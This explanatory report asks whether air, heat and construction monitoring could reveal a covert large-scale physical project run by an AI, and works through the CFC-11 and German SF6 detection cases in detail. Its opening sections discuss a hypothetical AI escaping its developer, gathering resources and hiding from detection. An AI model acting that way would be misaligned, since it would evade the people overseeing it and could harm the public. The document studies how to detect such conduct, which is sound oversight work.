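# Detecting covert large-scale physical projects by AI through environmental monitoring

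## Why a large physical project is hard to keep secret

Environmental monitoring is the regular measurement of air, water, land and energy use. Governments and scientists do most of it for reasons unrelated to secrecy, such as tracking the recovery of the ozone layer or checking climate pledges. The measurements sometimes reveal undeclared industrial activity. For example, air samples pointed to new production of CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas that countries had agreed to stop making.

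Some of the AI catastrophes that researchers discuss would require a great deal of physical work. This bears on the RAND Corporation's study of extinction risk, which is the background to Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). If an AI system began a dangerous physical project, alone or through people it had persuaded or paid, would the existing monitoring of air, land and energy reveal it?

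Nobody has confirmed a case of an AI covertly running a large physical project. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) examines how outsiders might detect an AI system operating beyond human control, drawing on interviews with 14 practitioners from fields such as cybersecurity and open-source investigation. One of its two scenarios involves a hypothetical agent that escapes its developer and gathers computing power, labour, money, energy and physical infrastructure. The paper describes its frameworks as exploratory because there is no real incident to test them on. Its three highest-ranked detection methods all rely on digital traces, such as chat transcripts and unexpected network connections. Monitoring air, heat and building work provides a different kind of evidence and has a much longer history.

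It is already technically possible for AI agents to hire people for physical tasks. They can do so through RentAHuman, a website that advertises more than 787,000 profiles, though AI agents still use it little. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a count of 779 listings by Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. Of these, 676 were labelled as coming from a human, 72 from an agent or bot, and 31 from "other", but the labels cannot be verified from the public data. The jobs are short. One listing in Porto paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, and someone did it even though the listing gave no reason. This suggests that people will carry out a small task without knowing its purpose, but it is weak evidence that they would do the same for a factory, which takes contractors, deliveries and months of work.

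### What grows with size

A signature is a measurable trace that an activity leaves outside its walls, such as the smell of bread in the street by a bakery. Large projects have large signatures mostly because matter and energy are conserved. Whatever material goes into a plant comes out as product, waste or leakage. If a process loses one percent of its output to the air, making a tonne of product releases ten kilograms of gas, and making a thousand tonnes releases ten tonnes. Similarly, nearly all the electricity a data center draws turns into heat, so a site running at 100 megawatts must continuously shed close to 100 megawatts of heat.

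Construction also leaves visible signs, such as cleared ground, access roads, cranes and a substation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite detection of new data centers, chip factories and power infrastructure as highly feasible. It adds that thermal images may show when a data center is in use, because chips that are constantly running and being cooled can keep it within a narrow temperature range all day. Data centers also need many specialized components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using suppliers' documents to help find hidden data centers.

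A project with a large physical signature can still be hard to identify. Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and analysts may struggle to tell either from other industrial buildings. The argument from size also applies only to projects that have to be large, so it gives little reassurance about dangerous work that fits in an ordinary laboratory.

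### Two ways of estimating an emission

Much of the best evidence comes from trace gases, which make up a very small share of the air. Scientists often measure them in parts per trillion (ppt), meaning molecules of the gas per trillion molecules of dry air. One part per trillion is equivalent to about one drop of ink in twenty Olympic swimming pools. One such gas is HCFC-141b, which is used to make insulating foam. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* (2022) used measurements from two monitoring networks, one run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the other called the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE). AGAGE's automatic instruments took a reading every two to four hours. Remote stations supplied data for the global estimate, and other stations supplied data for estimates of regions such as Europe and east Asia.

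A bottom-up estimate starts from what companies and governments report about production and use. It resembles working out how much a household eats from its shopping receipts. The National Academies' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions Information for Decision Making* (2022) gives the basic recipe: take a measure of activity, such as miles of gas pipeline, and multiply it by an emission factor, such as the methane that escapes per mile. Summed over all activities,

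emissions = Σ (activity × emission factor).

An undeclared factory adds nothing to this sum, because nobody has reported its activity.

A top-down estimate starts from measurements of the air, so an undeclared factory does count. The everyday version is a bath with a hidden tap: anyone who knows how fast the level is changing and how fast the drain empties can work out how much water is coming in. For a well-mixed gas, the simplest form of the calculation is

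emissions per year = yearly change in the total + total ÷ average lifetime.

A hypothetical gas with 1,000 gigagrams (Gg, or thousand tonnes) in the atmosphere and an average lifetime of 50 years would lose about 20 Gg a year through natural destruction. If measurements show the total falling by only 5 Gg in a year, about 15 Gg of new gas has entered the air. If reported emissions account for 5 Gg of that, the other 10 Gg are unexplained.

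A gap between the two estimates is a reason to look further, but it may have an ordinary explanation. Old refrigerators and foam leak for years, and the National Academies warn that activity data and emission factors can be out of date or unrepresentative. The next step is usually an inversion, which uses measured concentrations and wind data to estimate where the emissions came from and how large they were.

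### Two clocks

Detecting a project is of limited use once the damage is done. Detection latency is the time from the start of a project to the first finding that it exists. If a pipe under the kitchen floor starts leaking on Monday and a stain appears on Friday, the latency is four days, not counting the time it takes to find the pipe and get a plumber. The harm timeline is the time from the start of the project until its damage can no longer be prevented. In the kitchen, that is how long it takes the joists to rot beyond saving. For monitoring to help, the latency plus the time needed to locate, attribute and stop the project has to be shorter than the harm timeline.

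Nuclear inspectors use a similar comparison in their planning. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines "conversion time" as the time required to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of an explosive device, and the agency has used that figure to decide how quickly its inspectors must be able to detect a diversion. The estimate is deliberately short because it assumes that the necessary facilities already exist and that the violator has tested the process, and it leaves out transport and final assembly. The agency's term "detection time" means the time available to catch a step, whereas detection latency is the time it actually takes to catch it.

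The IAEA can set detection deadlines because it knows which materials it is guarding and what someone would do with them. Setting a deadline for detecting an AI project would first require deciding which project to base it on.

### From a signal to someone acting

Five things have to happen before monitoring prevents anything:

1. An instrument records a signal.
2. Someone recognises the signal as abnormal.
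3. Investigators locate the source.
4. They identify the operator.
5. Someone with the power to intervene acts.

Detecting a project requires recording evidence of it and then recognizing that evidence as unusual, and either step can fail. Recording depends on looking in the right place while there is still something to find. The IAEA accounts for this in its statistics with "persistence times", the periods over which evidence of an event remains detectable. A long-lived gas is still in the air years later, while a warm roof cools soon after the machines underneath switch off. Recognition requires a baseline and a person who compares new readings with it. Otherwise, an unusual reading can sit unnoticed in an archive for a long time.

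Locating a source is often harder than noticing that one exists. The National Academies point out that inversions remain limited in how well they can attribute emissions to specific sources, and a result that covers half a province is too coarse to identify a site to inspect. Even an exact location does not reveal who is responsible, which is one reason *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining satellite or aerial images with inspections of suspect sites. If an AI system started the project, identifying it could be harder still, because the company leasing the site might employ people who don't know that an AI is behind their work. Bollinger and colleagues expect attribution to get harder as an escaped agent acquires its own infrastructure and its connection to the laboratory that built it fades.

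Intervention requires legal authority and a willingness to use it. Bollinger and colleagues argue that current governance frameworks were not designed for loss of control over AI, which leaves it unclear who would be responsible for responding.

The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each of the five stages. The IAEA similarly treats detection as a combination of the probability of examining the right thing and the probability of correctly identifying what is wrong with it. If each stage had an 80% chance of success, regardless of what happened before, only about a third of cases would get through all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% figure is invented, but the example shows why a network with excellent instruments can still have a mediocre record of stopping covert projects.

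### Known targets and surprises

Most monitoring is designed to detect particular things. *Automated fragment formula annotation for electron ionisation, high resolution mass spectrometry* (Guillevic, Guillevic and colleagues, 2021) contrasts target or suspect screening, in which chemists test a sample only for compounds they already know or suspect are there, with non-target screening, in which they try to identify whatever the sample contains. By then, non-target screening was well established for water but still rare for air, though it had led to some discoveries there, including the greenhouse gas SF₅CF₃.

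A gas that nobody has analysed before is hard to identify. In the setup that Guillevic and colleagues used, a trap at about −150 °C concentrates the trace gases from up to six litres of air. A long, thin column separates them, an electron beam breaks the molecules apart, and a detector measures the masses of the pieces. Chemists then usually compare the resulting pattern, called a spectrum, with a library of known spectra. One standard library holds more than 250,000, but no library includes a new substance. In about 40% of spectra made this way, the intact molecule does not appear, so chemists have only its fragments to work from.

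Guillevic and colleagues developed a program that lists every combination of atoms that could account for each molecular fragment's mass, then discards those that don't fit other evidence, such as the natural proportions of isotopes. They tested it on more than 50 known compounds. For over 90% of the compounds, more than 90% of the fragment formulas were correct. The test shows that the method can work without a library of reference spectra, but not that it can find an unknown gas in ordinary air. They also cited potentially illicit emissions as a reason to use non-target screening more widely.

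Nuclear safeguards went through a comparable change in the 1990s. Inspectors had focused mainly on material at declared sites. After undeclared material and activities were found at undeclared locations in some states, the IAEA began to consider each state's nuclear activities as a whole. Its inspectors then had to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

Monitoring for every possible sign of a project produces many false alarms. The IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm in its accounting tests low, at 1% for instance, to limit the number of discrepancies that staff must investigate. At that rate, a single station testing for 50 gases once a day would produce roughly 180 false alarms a year. Open-ended monitoring therefore needs either stricter thresholds, which miss more real signs, or many more people to check the results.

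Unexpected findings often come from targeted monitoring. A station set up to measure a familiar gas records an amount that nobody expected, or wind data trace the gas to a place where nobody had reported making it. CFC-11 was one such case. A new substance that isn't in any reference library would be harder to detect.

### Human cases and an AI project

Every detection in the historical record concerns people, firms or states. Applying that record to an AI system requires several assumptions, some safer than others.

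A tonne of escaped gas raises the concentration by the same amount whether a person or an AI system ordered the work, and a megawatt of heat also has the same effect. An AI system might not need as large a plant as people have needed for the same purpose, since a better process might use less material or energy. It might also work faster. Human campaigns unfold over weeks or months, while Bollinger and colleagues think an AI agent could acquire resources in hours, though they mainly have digital resources in mind. The physical part of a project would probably speed up much less, because concrete still has to set and a large transformer still has to arrive by truck.

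Investigators also use what they know about human motives. One practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that money, legal exposure, bureaucracy and team size all constrain human adversaries and help analysts guess what they will do. Analysts would have none of that context for a rogue AI, which would make it harder to work out who is responsible but would have little effect on measuring a gas. Some of the people behind past cases may also not have known or cared that anyone was measuring, and an AI system that did know might try harder to stay hidden.

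Another weakness of the record is that it contains only projects that someone noticed. This would be a problem even if AI systems behaved exactly like people. The record can show that detection is possible, but we cannot estimate how likely it is without knowing how many projects went unnoticed.

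## How air-monitoring networks found banned CFC-11 production

For decades, manufacturers used a synthetic gas called CFC-11 to blow the bubbles in insulating foam, and also in refrigeration equipment and spray cans. When the gas reaches the stratosphere, sunlight breaks it apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a few exemptions for essential uses.

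After 2010, nearly all the CFC-11 entering the air should have come from foam and equipment made before the ban. Leaks from this reservoir, called the "bank", should shrink as it empties. Governments were reporting almost no production, so a bottom-up estimate could only show emissions falling, but air measurements showed that they had risen. Scientists published that finding about five years after the rise began, and it took another year to trace much of the gas to a region.

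### Clean air and passing plumes

NOAA and AGAGE both run stations far from industry. NOAA's include ones at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, on the Greenland ice sheet and at the South Pole. Wind mixes the emissions of many countries before the air reaches these stations, so their readings give a good estimate of the world total but are hard to trace to any single country.

Other stations stand downwind of industrial regions. The two most important in this case are Gosan, an AGAGE station on South Korea's Jeju Island, and Hateruma, on a small island in the far south of Japan. Polluted air can reach them within days, before it has thinned out. When it does, the measured concentration jumps and then drops back to the background level. Scientists exclude these spikes when calculating a global average but rely on them to find a source.

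*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) describes how NOAA samples background air. At 12 remote sites, staff fill a pair of flasks about once a week, when the wind blows from a clean direction, and send them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. Six of the sites also have automatic instruments that analyse the air several times a day. Staff use pairs of flasks so that a leak or contamination shows up as a difference between the two. After a detector upgrade in 2009, the typical difference was 0.25 ppt, or about 0.1%.

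In the laboratory, NOAA measures the separated gases with two kinds of detector. An electron capture detector registers how strongly a gas absorbs free electrons, which CFC-11 does strongly. A mass spectrometer counts charged fragments of a particular mass. Because the detectors work on different principles, a fault in one is unlikely to produce the same error in the other.

Both detectors produce an electrical signal, which staff convert to a concentration by comparing it with the signal from a standard, a cylinder of gas containing a carefully weighed amount of CFC-11. If the contents of the cylinder changed over the years, every later reading would shift too, and the shift would look like a change in the atmosphere. NOAA guards against this by repeatedly measuring separate sets of cylinders. Montzka and colleagues estimated that from 2010 to 2017 the calibration stayed consistent to within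 0.1 ppt for the mass spectrometer and about 0.2 ppt for the electron capture instruments.

Having two networks provides a further check, which was needed here. Between 2008 and 2012, NOAA's electron capture readings fell about 0.2 ppt a year faster than AGAGE's. The difference became negligible after NOAA revised its calibration scale in 2016.

### The balance of a gas in the air

To get from concentrations to emissions, scientists use a balance:

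dM/dt = E − M/τ

M is the mass of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, and dM/dt is its change per year, which is negative while the gas is declining. E is the mass emitted per year. τ (tau) is the average lifetime of the gas, so M/τ is the mass that natural processes destroy each year. This is the calculation for the bath with the hidden tap, written the other way round. M and dM/dt come from measurements, τ comes from studies of the stratosphere, and E is the unknown.

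The Associated Press (2018) reported that nature removes about 2 percent of the CFC-11 in the air each year, which implies a lifetime of about 50 years. Montzka and colleagues mostly used 57.5 years, to match their computer models of the atmosphere. The best published estimate was 52, with a range from 43 to 67. The choice of lifetime mainly affects the estimated level of emissions and has little effect on the estimated change. A shorter lifetime means that more gas is being destroyed, so emissions must have been higher both before and after 2012.

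One ppt of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24 Gg (24,000 tonnes), because the atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of air and a mole of CFC-11 weighs 137 grams. A background of 230 ppt therefore weighs about 5,500 Gg. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 96 Gg of that disappears each year.

If CFC-11 emissions are 54 Gg a year, the total in the atmosphere falls by 42 Gg a year, or about 1.8 ppt. If emissions rise by 13 Gg, to 67 Gg a year, the total still falls, by 29 Gg or about 1.2 ppt. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year makes a difference of roughly 0.5 ppt, or about 0.2 percent of the background. On a graph, the concentration would keep falling, but a little less steeply.

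NOAA's instruments could detect a change of that size, since the uncertainty in their global yearly average was only 0.1 to 0.2 ppt. But other things can change the slope by a similar amount. Stratospheric winds vary from year to year, which affects how quickly CFC-11 reaches the altitudes where sunlight destroys it and how quickly depleted air comes back down. Later simulations showed that this can shift the yearly rate of change by around 0.2 percent for one to three years at a time. The calibration difference between the two networks was also equal to nearly half of the 0.5 ppt.

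Extra emissions become easier to detect over time because they accumulate, while the weather's effects tend to cancel out. An additional 13 Gg a year raises the global average concentration about 0.5 ppt above what it would otherwise have been after one year, and about 1.6 ppt after three. The need to wait explains much of the delay in recognising the rise in CFC-11 emissions. It does not set a minimum detectable size, partly because scientists also had evidence that did not depend on the global average.

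### A decline that slowed

Forecasters had predicted that the decline in CFC-11 would speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002, as production ended and the foam bank ran down. Instead, the concentration fell at a steady 2.1 ppt a year for the decade before 2012. Montzka and colleagues took this as a sign that the gas was not fully understood. It also left scientists without a reliable forecast against which to judge the change after 2012.

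That change came after 2012. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017, the concentration fell by only 1.0 ppt a year. Montzka and colleagues used a model that applies the balance separately to three parts of the atmosphere: the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere, and the stratosphere. They estimated that emissions averaged 54 ± 3 Gg a year for 2002–2012 and 67 ± 3 Gg a year for 2014–2016, an increase of 13 ± 5 Gg a year, or about 25 percent.

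The slowdown from 2.1 to 1.0 ppt a year is about twice what an extra 13 Gg would cause. This is partly because the air held roughly 15 ppt less CFC-11 by 2015 than in the middle of the previous decade, so about 6 Gg less was being destroyed each year, which slows the decline even if emissions stay the same. The two figures also cover slightly different years.

Changes in the stratosphere alone could in principle have slowed the decline, and comparing the hemispheres was important for ruling that out. Most industry is in the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so the northern hemisphere always has a little more of an industrial gas than the southern. This difference increases with emissions. For CFC-11 it grew by 50 percent after 2012, while other long-lived gases showed no change as large or as sustained.

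Montzka and colleagues then tested the stratospheric explanation with three-dimensional simulations driven by recorded winds. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the measured one, and the difference between the hemispheres did not grow. Winds alone could not explain the observations, but they seemed to have contributed. The simulations suggested that the true increase in emissions might be up to 50 percent smaller than the simple model's 13 Gg.

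Autumn air samples from Mauna Loa, in Hawaii, suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia. Air from that region often reaches the observatory in autumn, carrying industrial gases such as HCFC-22, a refrigerant, and dichloromethane, a solvent. Levels of those two gases had risen and fallen together in the autumn samples every year since 2009. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them, and calculations of the air's path pointed to eastern Asia. This evidence was not conclusive, because Hawaii is thousands of kilometres from any of the possible sources.

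Montzka and colleagues concluded that the extra CFC-11 probably came from new, unreported production. They inferred this by elimination, since air samples don't show when a molecule was made. Demolishing old buildings also releases CFC-11, but they thought this was an unlikely cause. If the reported production figures were right, the share of stored CFC-11 escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in the developed countries that used the most CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Some chemical plants can make CFC-11 by accident, but probably not much, and they would normally capture most of it.

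NOAA scientists had already discussed the uneven decline at two conferences in 2016, when they were still asking whether changes in air movement or in the destruction of the gas might explain it. They submitted their paper in November 2017, and *Nature* published it on 16 May 2018.

### Asking the foam makers

Investigators then made faster progress than the atmospheric scientists could. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, used online business platforms to contact 25 Chinese companies that made rigid polyurethane foam or supplied its raw materials. According to Caixin Global's *China continues to dispute mounting CFC pollution evidence* (2019), 21 of them responded and 18 admitted using CFC-11. Within about a month of the *Nature* paper, EIA had a list of a few companies that were producing the gas, which it gave to the Chinese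 government before publishing its report.

Producers and traders repeatedly told EIA that most of China's foam industry still used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and gave better results. Some said they made the gas themselves, while others bought it from factories in undisclosed locations. Buckley and Fountain (2018) reported in the New York Times article *In a High-Stakes Environmental Whodunit, Many Clues Point to China* that interviews, documents and advertisements indicated that Chinese factories were a major source, and possibly the overwhelming one.

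These were admissions from people in the business, which air samples cannot provide. EIA later added physical evidence when independent laboratories found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies it had investigated. But the figure of 18 out of 21 does not show how common the practice was, because EIA did not draw a random sample and four of the 25 companies never replied. In *Blowing It* (2018), EIA calculated that use at the level the companies described could explain most of the emissions in the *Nature* paper, but this assumes that a small group of firms was typical of a very large industry.

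Chinese inspectors found illegal use at a much lower rate. The Chinese government's own *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), circulated by the UN Environment Programme, covers two campaigns. Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 enterprises and tested products from 394 of them with portable detectors. They punished six for illegally using CFC-11, with fines totalling 1.4 million yuan. Between June and August 2019, they inspected another 656, tested products from 322, and sent samples from 37 for further analysis. China Daily reported that the 2018 campaign had found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten companies.

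The contrast is hard to interpret. The inspections covered far more companies, but they began after the case had become international news, and the officials tested only some batches. A company that had used CFC-11 in the spring could have had none left by September. EIA asked companies about their practices, while the inspectors tested what was on site when they visited, so the two results could both be accurate.

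The authorities also found some of the producers they were looking for. In July 2018 they demolished two illegal CFC-11 factories, one behind a seafood-processing workshop in Liaoning Province and the other in an idle plant in Henan. In May 2019 they destroyed a third, also in Henan. Inspectors found 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11 at the first Henan site and 13 tonnes at the second.

EIA's evidence came from a market in which some buyers and sellers were willing to discuss the gas with a stranger who contacted them online. An AI system running a covert project might have nothing to sell, in which case investigators could not count on customers or traders to tell them about it. The air measurements therefore seem a safer precedent than the interviews, though this is an inference.

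### From spikes to a map

EIA had identified some of the companies involved, but working out how much of the global rise they accounted for required measurements from closer to the source. Most stations near industrial regions, mainly in Europe and North America, showed the expected gradual decline. But at Gosan and Hateruma, the spikes had grown since 2013, as some of the scientists recount in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*.

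A spike shows that the air recently passed over a source, but the source could be anywhere along the air's path. An inversion narrows down the location by combining many spikes that arrived on different winds. It starts by subtracting the background. If the clean-air level is 235 ppt and the station measures 245 ppt, the spike is 10 ppt.

The next step is to work out where the air has been. Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues did this in *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan* with a UK Met Office model called NAME. For each sample, the model uses weather records to trace 30,000 imaginary particles back from the station over the previous 12 days. Every 15 minutes, it marks the positions of particles within 100 metres of the ground, where they could have picked up emissions, on a grid with cells about 25 kilometres across. The resulting map, called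 a footprint, shows how sensitive the sample is to emissions from each place. Sensitivity is high where the air lingered near the ground, and close to zero where it never went or passed high overhead.

For any set of emissions, the footprint predicts how big the spike should be:

predicted spike = Σ (sensitivity to a region × emissions from that region).

In a simplified case, a station measures emissions from two regions, A and B. On Monday the air comes mainly over A, so each Gg a year emitted there adds 0.5 ppt at the station, while each Gg a year from B adds 0.1 ppt. On Thursday the wind has changed, and each Gg a year adds 0.1 ppt if it comes from A and 0.5 ppt if it comes from B. If Monday's spike is 5.2 ppt and Thursday's is 2.0 ppt, A must be emitting 10 Gg a year and B 2 Gg a year. If the wind had blown the same way on both days, both measurements would have been of the same mixture,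 and the station could not have separated the two regions' emissions.

Real inversions have far more places to estimate, and some of them hardly affect the measurements at all. Scientists therefore begin with a prior estimate, which is a first guess at the emissions in each place, along with a statement of how uncertain the guess is. The computer then looks for the emission map that makes this total as small as possible:

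Σ (mismatch with measurements ÷ expected error)² + Σ (change from prior ÷ uncertainty of prior)².

The first sum penalises maps that predict the wrong spikes, and the second penalises maps that stray far from the first guess, or prior. The measurements largely determine the estimates for areas whose emissions the station detects well. Estimates for areas it detects poorly stay close to the prior, so a map can look complete even though parts of it contain almost no new information.

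The expected error has to account for the weather records and the model of air movement as well as the instrument. Weather records are imperfect, and a model with coarse grid cells can show a plume passing slightly to one side of a station that it actually hit. Scientists can test how much these choices matter by varying them. When they repeated the analysis in 2021, they ran four separate inversion systems, using two different models of air movement. They also compared a prior that spread emissions evenly over the land with one that followed population, and the results were consistent. They excluded from their totals areas whose emissions would barely register at the stations.

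### Eastern China, and a second look from Taiwan

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, applied this approach to the Gosan and Hateruma data and found that emissions from eastern mainland China were 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came primarily from around the northeastern provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They found no evidence of a significant increase from any other country in eastern Asia, or from other parts of the world with enough data to detect one.

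The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. The ± 3.0 is one standard deviation, so if the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true increase was between 4 and 10 Gg a year, and only about a 1 percent chance that there was no increase.

Adcock and colleagues checked the result with samples they had collected in Taiwan. Between 2014 and 2018 they filled 135 steel canisters there, always in spring, when winds carry air from mainland Asia towards the island. The air in the canisters contained 226 to 272 ppt of CFC-11, on average 3 percent more than the background at Mauna Loa. Concentrations tended to be higher when the air had spent more time over East China. The correlation was moderate, at about 0.5, but it was below 0.3 for every other region.

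Adcock and colleagues estimated the emissions from ratios between gases instead of using an inversion. If plumes from a region always contain one molecule of CFC-11 for every ten of another gas, the region emits a tenth as many molecules of CFC-11. An existing estimate of the other gas's emissions can therefore be converted into one for CFC-11, after a correction for the different molecular weights. They did this with four other gases, using several published emission estimates. The results ranged from 12 to 27 Gg a year, with an average of 19 ± 5. Earlier studies had estimated about 12 Gg a year for 2008–2011, so the increase was 7 ± 5 Gg a year.

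The estimates do not all measure quite the same thing:

| Estimate | Area | Emissions (Gg a year) | Increase (Gg a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montzka and colleagues | World | 67 ± 3 in 2014–2016 | 13 ± 5 since 2002–2012 |
| Rigby and colleagues, NOAA data | World | 80 ± 3 in 2014–2017 | 17 ± 3 since 2008–2012 |
| Rigby and colleagues, AGAGE data | World | 75 ± 3 in 2014–2017 | 11 ± 3 since 2008–2012 |
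| Rigby and colleagues | Eastern mainland China | 13.4 ± 1.7 in 2014–2017 | 7.0 ± 3.0 since 2008–2012 |
| Adcock and colleagues | Eastern China or all of China | 19 ± 5 in 2014–2018 | 7 ± 5 since 2008–2011 |

Rigby and colleagues estimated higher global totals than Montzka and colleagues because they assumed a shorter lifetime for CFC-11 and included 2017. Rigby and colleagues attributed "at least 40 to 60 per cent" of the global rise to eastern China. Dividing the 7 Gg from eastern China by the two global increases of 17 and 11 Gg gives about 41 and 64 percent.

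The agreement between the two increases for China is reassuring, but the Taiwan check is weaker than it looks. An increase of 7 ± 5 would not be very convincing alone. The method assumes that the different gases come from the same places, which Adcock and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely to be strictly true, and samples taken only in spring could miss seasonal changes. The check is also only partly independent, because the published emissions for two of the four comparison gases came from inversions of measurements at Gosan, and in one case also at Hateruma. However, the canisters were new evidence, and the high concentrations in them did not depend on anyone else's calculation.

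### Tonnes in the air and tonnes in the warehouse

By this point, two bodies of evidence agreed about the country and the gas. The air data gave a quantity and a region, but could not identify a factory, an owner or a motive. The investigators had found those details, including addresses, though they had no reliable total.

The authorities seized far less CFC-11 than the rise in eastern China's emissions. According to China Daily, they seized and destroyed 84 tonnes from 2010 to mid-2018. Adding the amounts from the two Henan sites brings the total to about 127 tonnes, while eastern China's average emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Seizures count only the stock on site that day, so they would understate the output of a busy factory that ships its product quickly. But Clare Perry, EIA's climate campaign leader, told Cooling Post that the three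 illegal plants were also too small to explain the 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year that the treaty's technical experts thought someone was producing.

The experts' figure is several times higher than the increase in emissions because most of the gas used in foam stays there at first. Only about 4 to 25 percent escapes while the foam is being made, according to figures that Adcock and colleagues cite. The rest leaks out over decades or when someone breaks up the foam. Estimating production from emissions therefore depends on assumptions about how the gas was used. The air measurements also understated the eventual damage, since much of the new gas was still in walls and refrigerators.

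Besides searching for hidden factories, the Chinese government tightened control of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Sixteen enterprises in the country produced carbon tetrachloride as a by-product. Supervisors began visiting all 16 in June 2019, and the government required the plants to install equipment that continuously records how much they make. Meanwhile, ten manufacturers of HCFC-22 set up a hotline with rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for information about illegal production, sale or use of ozone-depleting substances.

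### The fall, and the part nobody traced

In early 2021, *Nature* published two papers showing that emissions had dropped again. In the announcement, Montzka called the episode "a major test of the Montreal Protocol" that the treaty appeared to have passed. The global analysis, based on NOAA and AGAGE data, found that emissions fell by 18 ± 6 Gg between 2018 and 2019, to about 52 Gg a year, close to the level before the rise. The regional analysis estimated eastern China's emissions at 5.0 ± 1.0 Gg in 2019, about 10 Gg a year less than in 2014–2017. At Mauna Loa, the autumn link between CFC-11 and the other industrial gases had disappeared by 2019.

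The same methods that revealed the problem therefore provided a test of the response that did not depend on China's own reports. They provide weaker evidence about why emissions fell. The timing fits the enforcement campaign, which most of the scientists involved regard as the probable explanation. But the regional analysis also examined carbon tetrachloride and a related gas, CFC-12, both of which can escape during CFC-11 production. Their emissions in eastern China had been higher than expected after 2013, and they fell one to two years before those of CFC-11. This suggests that production was already declining during 2017–2018, so some of the decline may have begun before the discovery became public.

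The gas already in the foam remained after production stopped. The regional analysis estimated that by 2019 eastern China's bank of stored gas could be up to 112 Gg larger than before the rise, and this gas will keep leaking for many years.

The source of the rest of the global rise is still unknown, which UNEP attributes to insufficient monitoring coverage. The size of the remainder is also uncertain. NOAA's summary of the 2022 international ozone assessment says only that scientists found the source region for "at least half" of the unexpected emissions. Adcock and colleagues calculated that China's share of the increase could be anywhere from 13 to 91 percent, which would leave 9 to 87 percent from unidentified sources.

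## The SF6 source in southern Germany and other unreported emissions

Unreported gas can come from plants that have permits and report their emissions every year, as well as from illegal factories like those found in the search for CFC-11. The success of that search in China encouraged the German Environment Agency to fund research on sulfur hexafluoride (SF6) in Germany, according to Industry Decarbonization's *Super-Emitter of the most Damaging Greenhouse Gas found in Germany*. The scientists estimated that about 30 tonnes a year was escaping from an area around Heilbronn and Bad Wimpfen, in Baden-Württemberg. The chemical company Solvay, which makes SF6 in Bad Wimpfen, had reported emissions of 56 kilograms for 2023.

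SF6 is colourless, non-toxic and very unreactive. It mainly insulates high-voltage electrical equipment, though manufacturers once also put it in soundproof windows and Nike put it in the soles of sports shoes. It is the strongest known greenhouse gas. One kilogram warms the climate about as much as 24 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and recent estimates of its lifetime in the air range from about 850 to 1,280 years. Scientists knew by 2010 that the world was emitting more SF6 than countries reported.

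### High readings in a south wind

Scientists at Goethe University Frankfurt first noticed unusual SF6 readings in 2020 at the university's Taunus Observatory on the Kleiner Feldberg, a mountain near the city. The observatory recorded the highest concentrations of any European station in its network, and they peaked when the wind blew from the south. The group's leader, Andreas Engel, calls this "puzzling" in the university's *24,000 times more harmful to the climate than CO2*. Air samples from Karlsruhe, further south, contained even more SF6.

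The world emits around 8,000 tonnes of SF6 a year, about 5,000 of them from China. Thirty tonnes is less than half a percent of the total, so this source would not have stood out in the global average as the extra CFC-11 did. It was noticeable because it happened to be near the Taunus Observatory, where readings occasionally jump by more than 10 ppt.

The German Environment Agency published the full analysis in April 2026. In *Climate Neutrality by 2050*, Engel and Meixner (2026) describe first collecting every set of SF6 measurements they could find in Germany and converting them to a common calibration scale. Before the project, the agency had measured the gas regularly at only two stations. The data from one, Schauinsland, contained implausible jumps that nobody had the resources to correct, so the scientists left that station out.

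The scientists had planned only to compare how often each station recorded polluted air, but a chance to work with the UK Met Office let them run an inversion using 22 European stations. They repeated the inversion 24 times, leaving out a tenth of the observations each time, to see how much the result depended on particular measurements. They also tried removing whole stations. The results below are in tonnes a year, and the "hot spot" is the area of high emissions in the southwest.

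| Estimate | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot spot, all 22 stations | 59 ± 16 | 35 ± 13 | 32 ± 12 | 29 ± 11 |
| Hot spot, without Taunus and Karlsruhe | 36 ± 20 | 37 ± 19 | 38 ± 19 | 25 ± 15 |
| Hot spot, without any German station | 32 ± 24 | 47 ± 20 | 41 ± 18 | 2 ± 17 |
| All of Germany, all 22 stations | 112 ± 26 | 118 ± 20 | 93 ± 19 | 89 ± 15 |
| All of Germany, as reported to the UN | 132 | 113 | 88 | – |

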